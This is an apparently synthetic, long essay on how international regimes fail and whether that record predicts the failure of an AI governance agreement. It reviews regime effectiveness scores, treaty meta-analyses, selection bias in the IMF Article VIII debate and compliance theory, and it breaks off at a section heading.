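# Failed, hollowed-out and captured international regimes as evidence about the prospects of an AI agreement

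## The argument from failed regimes and how a failure is diagnosed

An international regime is the set of rules, institutions and routine practices through which states govern one issue together. Most regimes have a treaty at their center, including those for whaling, chemical weapons, trade, shipping and the ozone layer. A few regimes changed what states do on a large scale. Some never got past a draft, some came into force without inspectors, and some kept meeting for decades after governments had stopped paying attention.

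Political scientists have studied failed international regimes since the 1980s, mostly to learn when cooperation between states works. Now that governments, researchers and AI companies are discussing whether states should govern advanced AI by agreement, these failures can also be used to predict that such an agreement would break down.

### What the skeptics argue, and against what

The best-known proposal is an inspectorate for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) describes the main versions, in which the new body would set safety standards and monitor compliance. In some versions it would also track advanced AI chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium, and verify what their owners use them for. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed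 an "island", a single secure joint laboratory for research on superintelligence, with a ban on such research everywhere else. Related proposals would cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a single model, which would also require monitoring chips.

Against all of these, the argument from the record runs as follows when one gives it its full strength.

1. An AI agreement worth signing would require the leading states to give up an advantage, and it would hold only if each could check on the others.
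2. When states have tried to govern issues with those features, the regimes have mostly failed. States never concluded them, left out inspection, ignored the rules, let the regulated industry shape them, or disabled the court.
3. AI has those features to at least the same degree.
4. Nobody has found an institutional design that reliably overcomes them.
5. An AI regime would therefore probably fail too, and the states that honored it would have held back for nothing.

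The conclusion is probabilistic, so one successful treaty does not refute it. The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it seems to, because without that premise the failures are just a list of mistakes to avoid.

Hardly anyone defends all five steps in one place. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), comes closest on the first and third. Lewis holds that an agreement needs a shared perception of threat, a common will to address it, and few participants, because each additional party makes agreement harder. It also needs durable technical thresholds, such as the payload and range limits used to control missile exports, and Lewis thinks nobody understands AI well enough to write them. Lewis sees verification as a further difficulty, and concludes that calls for an AI treaty are premature and that amending existing non-proliferation agreements would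 do more good. But Lewis does not survey failed regimes, and some of the history in the article is encouraging. Lewis recalls, for example, that the Cuban Missile Crisis inspired a generation of arms agreements.

The United States government goes further. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). President Trump repeated the position at the UN General Assembly in September, saying he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Washington would also press the other members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new oversight bodies for AI, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

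These statements appeal to growth and distrust of bureaucracy, and hardly at all to the history of treaties. The closest they come to a historical argument is a remark from Trump's speech, quoted by Borenstein (2026) in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, that the people who now warn about AI are the same people who issued dire warnings about the climate. That remark concerns the record of forecasters. The refusal matters here because a regime without the leading AI power would have a large gap from the start. Opinion elsewhere is less settled. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected. Lewis considered China unwilling to engage in serious talks, but The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described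 it as not opposed to oversight within the UN framework.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of this literature object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands, so nuclear institutions are a poor model for it. But if AI is too different from uranium for the IAEA to be a useful model, then the IAEA's troubles may also be weak evidence for skeptics who expect an AI agreement to fail. Hatz replies that a precedent can be instructive without a close resemblance, since we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not transfer to AI. Learning from a failed regime, however, requires knowing why it failed.

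### How a treaty comes to bind a state

After diplomats agree on a treaty's text, states sign it, which usually signals support and little else. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The treaty's own obligations apply only after ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to them, often with its parliament's approval. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Many treaties also require a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force for anyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not.

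When a state ratifies a treaty, it can sometimes attach a reservation, which excludes or alters a particular provision for that state alone. Some treaties forbid reservations. Amendment is slow because a change generally applies only to the members that accept it. To avoid this delay, some treaties let members change a technical schedule for everyone by vote, but include an objection procedure, which lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Finally, most treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires three months' notice, and North Korea invoked its withdrawal clause in 2003.

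Governments can therefore withhold or withdraw consent at several stages, and they seldom have to break a rule they dislike. A member's departure does not always destroy the organization. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that some kinds of withdrawal speed an organization's death, but that the exit of a regional hegemon can stimulate reform or bring countries back in.

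### What counts as a failure

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what the agreement requires of it. Effectiveness is how far the regime changed conduct or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. Full compliance can have no effect if the rule asks nothing new of states, and a state that falls short of a demanding rule may still have changed its conduct a good deal. Verification, the collection and checking of evidence on whether parties comply, directly addresses only compliance.

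Regimes also go wrong in different ways. States may never agree on one at all, as happened with the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They may make an agreement and then violate it. A hollowed-out regime still exists in law and its members still meet, but it no longer performs its main function. In a captured regime, decisions are controlled by the interests that the regime should regulate. Members may also dissolve a regime, but this does not always mean that it failed, since an organization can close because it has finished its work or another has taken over its tasks.

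The best counts of how common each condition is cover organizations, the bodies with offices and staff that many regimes set up. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, followed 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 and coded their condition year by year. Gray coded about 52 percent as alive, 38 percent as "zombies" and 10 percent as dead. The dead were those that the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard directory, had dropped or listed as inactive. To identify zombies, Gray used a gravity model, a formula that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An organization was a zombie if it still showed activity but its members traded less with each other than the model predicted.

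That is a reasonable but crude yardstick for bodies that promise free trade. Members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat can influence, and an organization that does poorly on trade may do well at something else. Gray's own example is the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade but then built what many observers regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

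Gray's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), warns against treating dormancy as failure. A dormant organization keeps its legal authority and its meeting room, at low cost, in case governments want to use them again. The body that administered the Marshall Plan in Europe lost its purpose in the 1950s and produced less and less, and anyone assessing it in 1958 would have judged it a failure. But its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

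*Death of international organizations*, a survival analysis by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, finds that more than a third of intergovernmental organizations of every kind created since 1815 have died. Neither this figure nor Gray's 10 percent measures how often treaties fail. The two differ largely because of method, since Gray studied only one type of organization over 65 years and asked what state each was in during a given year.

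### Five causes, and a test for each

A reformer needs to know why a regime is dormant before deciding what to do about it. Gray's brief separates cases in which members do not want action from cases in which they want it but the organization lacks the staff or skill to deliver. Reformers cannot make up for a lack of political will with new rules or settle a quarrel among members with more money. A finer division into five causes, each with a counterfactual question, helps in judging the skeptics' argument.

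| Cause | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Problem structure | The incentives, number of actors and visibility of conduct make the issue hard to govern before any institution exists | Had the issue involved fewer states, smaller gains from cheating or more visible conduct, would the same institution have worked? |
| Enforcement failure | Violations go undetected or carry no adequate cost | Had other members detected the violations and made them costly, would conduct have changed? |
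| Legitimacy failure | Members or publics no longer accept the body's right to decide | Had they accepted that right, would they have followed the same decisions? |
| Capture | The interests that the body should regulate control its decisions | Had those interests lost their control, would the body have decided differently? |
| Design failure | A rule of the institution, such as a veto or opt-out, did the damage, and the drafters could have written it differently | Had they written it differently, and had the same states still joined, would the outcome have changed? |

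The condition in the last row, that the same states still join, is important. If the important members would have refused a treaty with a better rule, then the bad rule was a condition of their joining, and the trouble lies in the problem structure. Skeptics tend to read design flaws this way. In a 2018 article, Gray doubts one version of this argument, that states deliberately give poor tools to organizations they expect to fail. No state has to create an international organization, and few would rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to fail.

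The founders of CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organization, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honor the Guyanese prime minister's part in creating the organization. Guyana was fairly well off by regional standards at the time, but it later grew poor and its capital became dangerous, and the secretariat could no longer fill its senior posts. Nobody had intended this, and choosing another city might have avoided it.

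More than one cause can pass its test in the same case. Wasil describes what happened in 2021 after the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found Syria in violation of the chemical weapons treaty. The organization suspended Syria's privileges, but it relies on the UN Security Council for anything stronger, and Russia, which holds a veto there, backed Syria. The Council might have acted if no member had a veto, which points to design. It might also have acted, even with the veto in place, if Russia had no stake in the Syrian government, which points to the interests of the states involved. The result was also an enforcement failure. All three diagnoses are correct because the outcome needed all three conditions.

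The opposite pattern, in which either of two causes would have been enough alone, is more misleading. Removing only one of them leaves the outcome unchanged, so neither appears to matter. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) reports something close to this in its data. A demanding decision rule, such as unanimity, can hold a regime back, and so can a balance of power that favors the states least interested in progress, but where one of these is present, the other adds little. An investigator who suspects such a case has to test what happens when both causes are removed together.

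### Measuring effectiveness

A regime's effectiveness depends on how the actual outcome compares with what would have happened without it, and researchers in Oslo and Potsdam have tried to quantify this. Their score uses three quantities: the outcome without the regime, the actual outcome, and the collective optimum, meaning the best result for the members as a group. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, by Helm and Sprinz, first applied the score to two treaties on cross-border air pollution.

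effectiveness = (no-regime outcome − actual outcome) ÷ (no-regime outcome − collective optimum)

The score is the improvement the regime achieved divided by the improvement that was possible. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved all of the possible improvement.

Suppose fleets in a fishery would catch 100 thousand tons with no regime, they actually catch 80 thousand, and the optimum is 50 thousand. The score is (100 − 80) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.4. If the treaty set the limit at exactly 80 thousand tons and every fleet complied, the score would still be 0.4, because the treaty required less than half of the restraint that was needed. Whether such a regime has failed depends on the test used, because it made a difference but did not solve the problem.

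Two of these three numbers are estimates, and the no-regime figure is the more troublesome when judging whether a regime mattered. If the fleets would have caught only 90 without the treaty, the score drops to 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. If they would have caught 110, it rises to 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. An error of a tenth in the no-regime figure, which nobody can observe, can therefore cut the score by more than a third or raise it by a quarter.

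Helm and Sprinz suggested using game theory to derive the figure as a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no state could do better by changing only its own choice. Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, objected that some games have several such equilibria, in which case the method yields no single answer. Young also held that the equilibrium assumes no coordination at all, which makes it a worst case and makes the regime look more effective than it was. It also ignores population, technology and the economy, which change outcomes whatever states negotiate. In the fishery, a jump in fuel prices might have kept boats in port, and the method would credit that to the treaty.

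Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, concede the point about several equilibria. They also accept that the model leaves out important forces, but reply that every theory in political science does so. They dispute the criticism of the worst case. In laboratory games where self-interested players should contribute nothing to a common pot, people who play once contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money. Hovi and colleagues take this as a sign that players may care about more than money, in which case a properly specified equilibrium would already include some cooperation.

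Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, judged that the revised score still fails to solve the basic problems with the no-regime outcome and the optimum. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, added that the score does not deal adequately with time. For example, without a treaty, fishing fleets might catch 100 units this year but deplete the stock so much that they could catch only 40 in ten years. The no-regime catch would then be lower than the actual catch under the treaty, and a formula that rewards lower catches would no longer make sense.

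In practice, the number is useful mostly because using it requires anyone who calls a regime a failure to say what would have happened without the regime and what the best attainable result was.

### What coded comparisons of regimes found

If the skeptics are right that some problems defeat institutions, a comparison across many regimes should show it. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published the first large attempt at such a comparison, the Oslo-Seattle project, in 2002. They split 14 regimes, nearly all environmental, into components and phases, which gave 44 cases, 37 of them usable. Researchers then coded each case from detailed case studies. In the project's theory, a regime's performance depends on the type of problem and on problem-solving capacity. The type of problem covers how "malign" it is, meaning how badly the parties' interests conflict, and how poorly the parties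 understand it. Problem-solving capacity covers the institution's rules and staff, the distribution of power, and the skill of whoever leads.

High-capacity regimes dealing with well-understood problems and no malign interests had about a 95 percent chance of producing a significant or major improvement in behavior, compared with about 11 percent for low-capacity regimes dealing with malign, poorly understood problems.

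Skeptics could fairly quote the second figure. But the two situations differ in three respects at once, so the contrast cannot show which respect matters most. Breitmeier and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these factors. They also used a second collection, the International Regimes Database, which covers 23 environmental regimes divided into 92 components. Two experts coded most components independently, for 172 codings in all. The table gives average partial correlations, which measure how closely each factor is associated with success after controlling for the other factors one at a time. A negative value means the factor is associated with worse results.

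| Factor | Oslo-Seattle: change in behavior | Oslo-Seattle: problem solved | Database: compliance | Database: change in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the problem | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Malign interests | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Institutional capacity | 0.20 | 0.32 | no figure | no figure |
| Power on the side of states that want action | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
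| Deep or dense rules | no figure | no figure | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In the Oslo-Seattle cases, conflicting interests did surprisingly little harm by themselves. The damage came when they coincided with poor knowledge of the problem, a combination the study calls "lethal" for problem-solving. Good knowledge reduced the effect of the conflict. The regime's rules also mattered. In the database, regimes with demanding, detailed rules did better on both measures. Those with legally binding rules did not, and binding rules were even associated with smaller contributions to solving the problem, perhaps because states avoid binding themselves when a rule is demanding.

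The relationship between power and compliance differs between hard problems and easy ones. In the database, the correlation between compliance and power on the side of the states pressing for action was 0.53 where interests clashed most and −0.14 where they largely agreed. Strong leadership by willing states therefore seems to matter mainly where the skeptics expect failure.

These findings are imprecise because the samples are small, phases of one regime are not independent cases, and the data come from expert judgments. Apart from satellite communication and nuclear non-proliferation in the Oslo-Seattle set, the regimes deal with the environment, where a rival's cheating rarely threatens a state's survival. The skeptics' argument also needs evidence about why regimes decline, and these studies provide little. Breitmeier and colleagues tested whether their model could account for changes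 within a regime from one period to the next. It did fairly well on improvements, but it missed every decline that occurred, and none of the declines it predicted took place. The absence of the factors that help a regime succeed evidently does not explain why a working one decays, so there is little choice but to examine individual regimes in detail.

### The trouble with a list of failures

Arguing from individual failed regimes raises an old problem of method, because whoever compiles a list of failures selects the cases by their outcome. There are many to choose from, since more than a third of all intergovernmental organizations since 1815 are now defunct. The same nine cases could appear on the list whether most regimes work tolerably or nearly all fail.

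Selecting only failed regimes also makes it hard to identify the causes of failure, because there are no successes to compare them with. Suppose that seven of nine failed regimes lacked inspectors. This would be evidence for inspection only if successful regimes lacked inspectors less often. If seven in nine successful regimes also lacked them, the comparison would show no connection between inspection and the outcome.

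Evidence of success can be manipulated in the same way. The regimes in the database had better results than those in the Oslo-Seattle project, but the problems they faced were also less malign on average (0.55 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1). Breitmeier and colleagues attribute part of the difference in results to the choice of cases.

Researchers could answer the objection by choosing a set of agreements before looking at how they turned out, then finding the share that changed anything. A 2022 review of treaty evaluations attempted roughly this. An average would still not be enough, because an agreement on AI would resemble some treaties much more than others. Mitchell, a political scientist who compares environmental agreements, argues that research can now move beyond asking whether an agreement had influence to asking which agreements had more, and why. For the skeptics' case, this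 means comparing each failed regime with a working one that faced a similar problem. If the two differ in one rule and in their results, that rule may explain the failure. If every regime with that kind of problem failed, whatever its rules, the skeptics' fourth premise gains real support.

Both data sets include only regimes with a legally binding agreement, so they omit attempts that collapsed in negotiation, the most complete kind of failure. Success rates among existing regimes therefore overstate the chances of an agreement that states have yet to negotiate. This bias supports the skeptics' case, and their opponents seldom mention it.

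## What statistical studies find about the effects of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, is the largest study of whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto and his team spent ten years gathering statistical evaluations of treaties between more than two countries, so they did not pick cases for their outcomes.

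The paper's findings are narrower than its title, which favors skeptics of treaties. States choose which treaties to join, and political scientists have argued since at least 2005 about how this affects the interpretation of such findings.

### The 2022 review

Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. Only 82 were good enough and reported enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

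The evaluations measured outcomes as different as trade, pollution, health and torture, so the team needed a common scale. In the plan for the study, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed to compare the sizes of effects:

standardized mean difference = difference in average outcome ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

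For the finished review the team converted results to Z-statistics instead, according to a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. In its usual form, a Z-statistic is

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

Z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty cuts emissions by an estimated 2 percent with a standard error of 1 percentage point, Z is 2. Z is also 2 if the estimated cut is 20 percent and the standard error is 10 points. A high Z is therefore clear evidence of some effect, but the effect may be small.

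The table shows the results by field. The treaty counts come from *More harm than good*, a report on the study in the magazine Down To Earth.

| Field | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security | 28 in all | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four |

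"No measurable effect" means that the confidence interval around the average included zero. That can happen because the treaties did nothing, because some helped and others did harm, or because there are too few good studies to tell. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties either have not worked or lack rigorous studies that could show a benefit.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Evaluations linked it to lower human rights ratings from Amnesty International and, oddly, to more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. The convention is also hard to evaluate because nearly every country has ratified it, most in the first half of the 1990s, so researchers have hardly any non-members for comparison.

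### Enforcement, and how little the sample says about it

The review also compared four kinds of mechanism. Transparency mechanisms make members share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, complaint mechanisms settle grievances, and enforcement mechanisms impose sanctions such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than the rest. Nautilus quotes Poirier as saying that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

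This finding is much weaker than it sounds. The table shows that only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. The advantage of enforcement in those fields therefore seems to come from two treaties, which may have differed from the other 31 in many ways. No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the review cannot show whether sanctions make arms control work. Some readers have nevertheless applied the result well beyond environmental treaties. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, for example, cites it as a reason to doubt health treaties that lack enforcement.

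A larger sample might be hard to assemble. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen writes in *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* that where environmental agreements have procedures for following up on promises, these are explicitly meant to help members and exclude sanctions.

The finding that oversight made no difference is uncertain evidence against relying on inspectors, because states may insist on monitoring precisely where they distrust each other. Treaties with oversight would then have harder problems to solve from the start, and a comparison between treaties cannot easily separate the effect of inspectors from that of distrust.

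### What else the review leaves open

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, according to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), and the review analyzed 53 of them. This comparison somewhat understates the review's coverage because many treaties are routine arrangements between two countries, but coverage is thin even among the larger agreements. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) compiled a dataset of nearly 700 international environmental agreements, while the review's conclusion about the environment is based on five, including the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

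The choice of outcomes was also unusual. In their 2016 plan, Hoffman and colleagues included only outcomes related to health or its social determinants, but defined these broadly enough to cover armed conflict, trade and finance. They also stated that they would pool very different outcomes and then examine how much the results varied. As a result, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), gets credit for reducing child labor, although that was not its purpose.

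Most evaluations compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. If a treaty changes conduct among members and non-members alike, the first kind of comparison will miss the effect. A treaty that prevents a rare disaster is also hard to evaluate statistically because there are few events to count, and this affects security treaties in particular.

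Evaluators also have to separate a treaty's effects from those of the policies it recommends. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* makes this distinction for the tobacco treaty that governments adopted in 2003. Good evidence already showed that many tobacco control policies reduce smoking, but not that countries needed a treaty to adopt them. The evaluation found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after 2003.

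In the review, evaluations that measured change from signature found the largest effects. Those that measured it from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured it from entry into force found none, Democracy Without Borders reports. Hoffman and Poirier infer that treaties work mainly through the attention and peer pressure surrounding a negotiation. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they had already begun to change.

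### Selection bias and the IMF's Article VIII

Suppose 100 states are considering a treaty. Half of them already intend to behave as it requires, and they break its rule in 20 percent of years. The other half break it in 80 percent of years, and joining the treaty changes neither rate. If 40 of the willing states and 10 of the unwilling ones sign, signatories will break the rule in 32 percent of years and non-signatories in 68 percent. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty reduced violations by 36 percentage points.

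This is selection bias. A researcher could remove it by comparing willing states only with other willing states, but states' intentions are hard to observe.

The best-known dispute over the problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict the current account, so residents may buy and use foreign currency to pay for imports and other ordinary transactions abroad. Each member decides when to accept and cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for not accepting.

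In a 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons examined up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, signatories restricted the current account in 26 percent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), and non-signatories in 76 percent (1,326 of 1,746). After controlling for economic conditions and other measured differences, Simmons found that signatories were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, because a government that signs and then restricts payments loses credibility with investors.

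*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) counters that many states changed their conduct before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent. From then until they signed, their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The IMF's practice helps explain this, since it usually pressed members to lift their restrictions first and urged them to sign only afterward. Von Stein compares the situation to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Differences in health between those who took it and those who didn't could then come from the drug or from whatever led people to choose it.

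Von Stein's remedy was a model with three equations. One predicts whether a state signs, another whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and a third whether a non-signatory does. Each equation has a term for influences that nobody measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and the model estimates how these terms move together. The reasoning behind it is simple:

measured gap = effect of signing + effect of unmeasured differences between the groups

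Among signatories, the estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and those on restricting payments was −0.53, so the influences that led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After accounting for these influences, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had liberalized, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens out governments that are not already prepared to comply, which fits the theory that states sign only shallow commitments. Investors can still learn something from a signature, because preparing to sign takes effort that an unwilling government would not make.

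Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, a government will make the promise only when it expects to keep it. The same consequences may later deter it from imposing restrictions when an unexpected crisis makes them tempting. They would also credit the treaty with some of the improvement before signature, since governments might improve their policies to make their promise believable. Von Stein had considered this possibility and doubted it. Future signatories restricted less than other states even long before they signed, and the share with restrictions rose somewhat about two years after signature, which would be odd if governments were trying to build a reputation.

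Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. One variable marked the years after a state had signed, so it predicted membership almost perfectly, and the standard method cannot produce reliable estimates under those conditions. They then changed one assumption at a time. For states one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect was about 16 points with no correction for selection and 13 points with it. Most of the fall from 27 points therefore came from other choices, mainly how each model handled the passage of time.

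Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They sought partners for 66 cases of a country signing among 1,634 six-year periods in which countries had not signed. Partners had to have the same recent record of restrictions and a similar estimated probability of signing. They used openness to capital flows, GATT membership and democracy as signs of political will. In the year after signature, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to impose restrictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

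The interval is wide, and matching removes only measured differences. About a third of the signatories also dropped out because no comparable non-signatory existed. Those that remained had barely reformed before signing. In one of the matched samples, restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent over the four years before signature. The 24-point estimate thus describes states where the treaty could still change a good deal. Von Stein's doubts carry more weight for states that had already lifted their restrictions, where a treaty had little left to change.

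### Human rights treaties and the changing standard

Human rights treaties are a harder test, because a government that tortures prisoners rarely loses trade or faces retaliation for it. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected. Her explanation was that ratification lets a government declare its support for a norm, which can relieve the pressure for real change.

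Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) found more favorable but conditional effects. Citizens of stable democracies gain little from a human rights treaty because they mostly have the rights already, and citizens of stable dictatorships cannot safely invoke it. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them. In those countries, a treaty can put an issue on the legislature's agenda, support a lawsuit or give campaigners something to organize around. Swaine (2012) noted that pressure from other governments has only a small part in this account. If Simmons is right, an average over all members will hide much of a treaty's effect.

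Researchers usually score governments' human rights records from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that the people who write these reports have come to look harder for abuses, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A government could therefore improve while its score stayed the same. Because ratifications also increased over the decades, stricter reporting could make ratification look harmful when it was not.

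Fariss built a model that let the standard behind these scores change from year to year. It used records of mass killings, which researchers revise as evidence comes in, as a consistent baseline. On the corrected scores, respect for human rights had improved, and ratification of the UN Convention Against Torture was associated with better conduct. A changing standard may also affect the 2022 review's findings, since some of its evidence against the children's convention consists of Amnesty ratings, but it would not explain the result on child labor.

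The upward trend in Fariss's corrected scores comes from the data on rare mass killings. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still obtained the trend. When they gave all the indicators similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Even if Fariss is right about the scores, the positive correlation could still reflect which governments choose to ratify. Whether human rights treaties improve or worsen practices on average therefore remains in dispute. Down To Earth mentions one evaluation in which signatories of the torture convention became less likely to torture and another in which they became more likely to.

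### What a forecaster can take from this

Even the exception for trade is less settled than the 2022 review suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on how much the WTO and GATT affect trade. The estimates vary widely in size, statistical significance and even sign. They also reflect a record built up over decades, so they provide little evidence about how the WTO will perform without a working appeal court.

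Human rights conditions attached to trade agreements have had mixed results. In a working paper, Jung studied countries that entered trade agreements with the European Union, using data from 1991 to 2019. Jung found that governments adapted their conduct during negotiations, but that improvement after ratification was less likely where a country had close ties to regional trade groups dominated by human rights abusers. The timing is consistent with the 2022 review and suggests that the prospect of a valuable agreement can change conduct before any legal obligation exists.

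None of these studies estimates the share of treaties that work, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. The 2022 review averaged evaluations within each field, and an average near zero could reflect many useless treaties and a few very good ones. "Most treaties fail" is therefore a poor base rate. A better starting assumption is that treaties outside trade and finance probably have modest effects on average, with wide variation in both directions.

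A forecaster should also discount any claim that a treaty works if the evidence is that its members behave better than non-members. In the Article VIII data the raw gap was 50 points, while later estimates of the effect soon after signing or liberalizing ranged from about 13 to 24 points, roughly a quarter to a half of that gap. One article of one treaty is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to cut the claimed effect by at least half.

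Statistical studies provide very little evidence about security agreements. They give some support to the skeptics' premise that regimes outside trade have a poor record. They provide almost no evidence for or against the premise that no institutional design can overcome the problem, because the largest review included no security treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

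## Why states can comply fully and change little

The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly every country respects nearly all of international law, and keeps nearly all of its own commitments, with only rare lapses. D'Amato calls this the one sentence about international law that has stood the test of time. Simmons notes that even Hans Morgenthau, a realist who held that states keep a bargain only while it suits them, thought compliance fairly widespread.

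Henkin's remark is compatible with the weak average effects in the 2022 review, because a state can comply fully with a treaty that requires only what it was going to do anyway. The dispute is over how many treaties are like that and what happens when governments try to write more demanding ones.

### The managerial school

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out that nobody had supplied evidence for Henkin's remark, and they doubt that anyone could. For example, Iraq had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, but it is unclear how to weigh that against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes take as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and they give reasons for it. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of weighing the pros and cons again. States need not join a treaty that harms their interests,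 and long negotiations can change what they take those interests to be. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law, as people do.

Chayes and Chayes argue that states that fall short of their obligations have seldom decided to cheat. Often the text is ambiguous. The GATT trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their American sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules. Other states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls, mostly because developing countries lacked the expertise to collect the data. Some obligations also take years to carry out, so a state that is on its way to complying can look delinquent in the meantime.

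If these are the usual causes of noncompliance, punishment is a poor remedy. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency, backed by persistent pressure on governments to explain themselves. They argue that a treaty needs only enough compliance to protect its purpose, much as American police tolerate highway traffic running perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

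### The reply from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom

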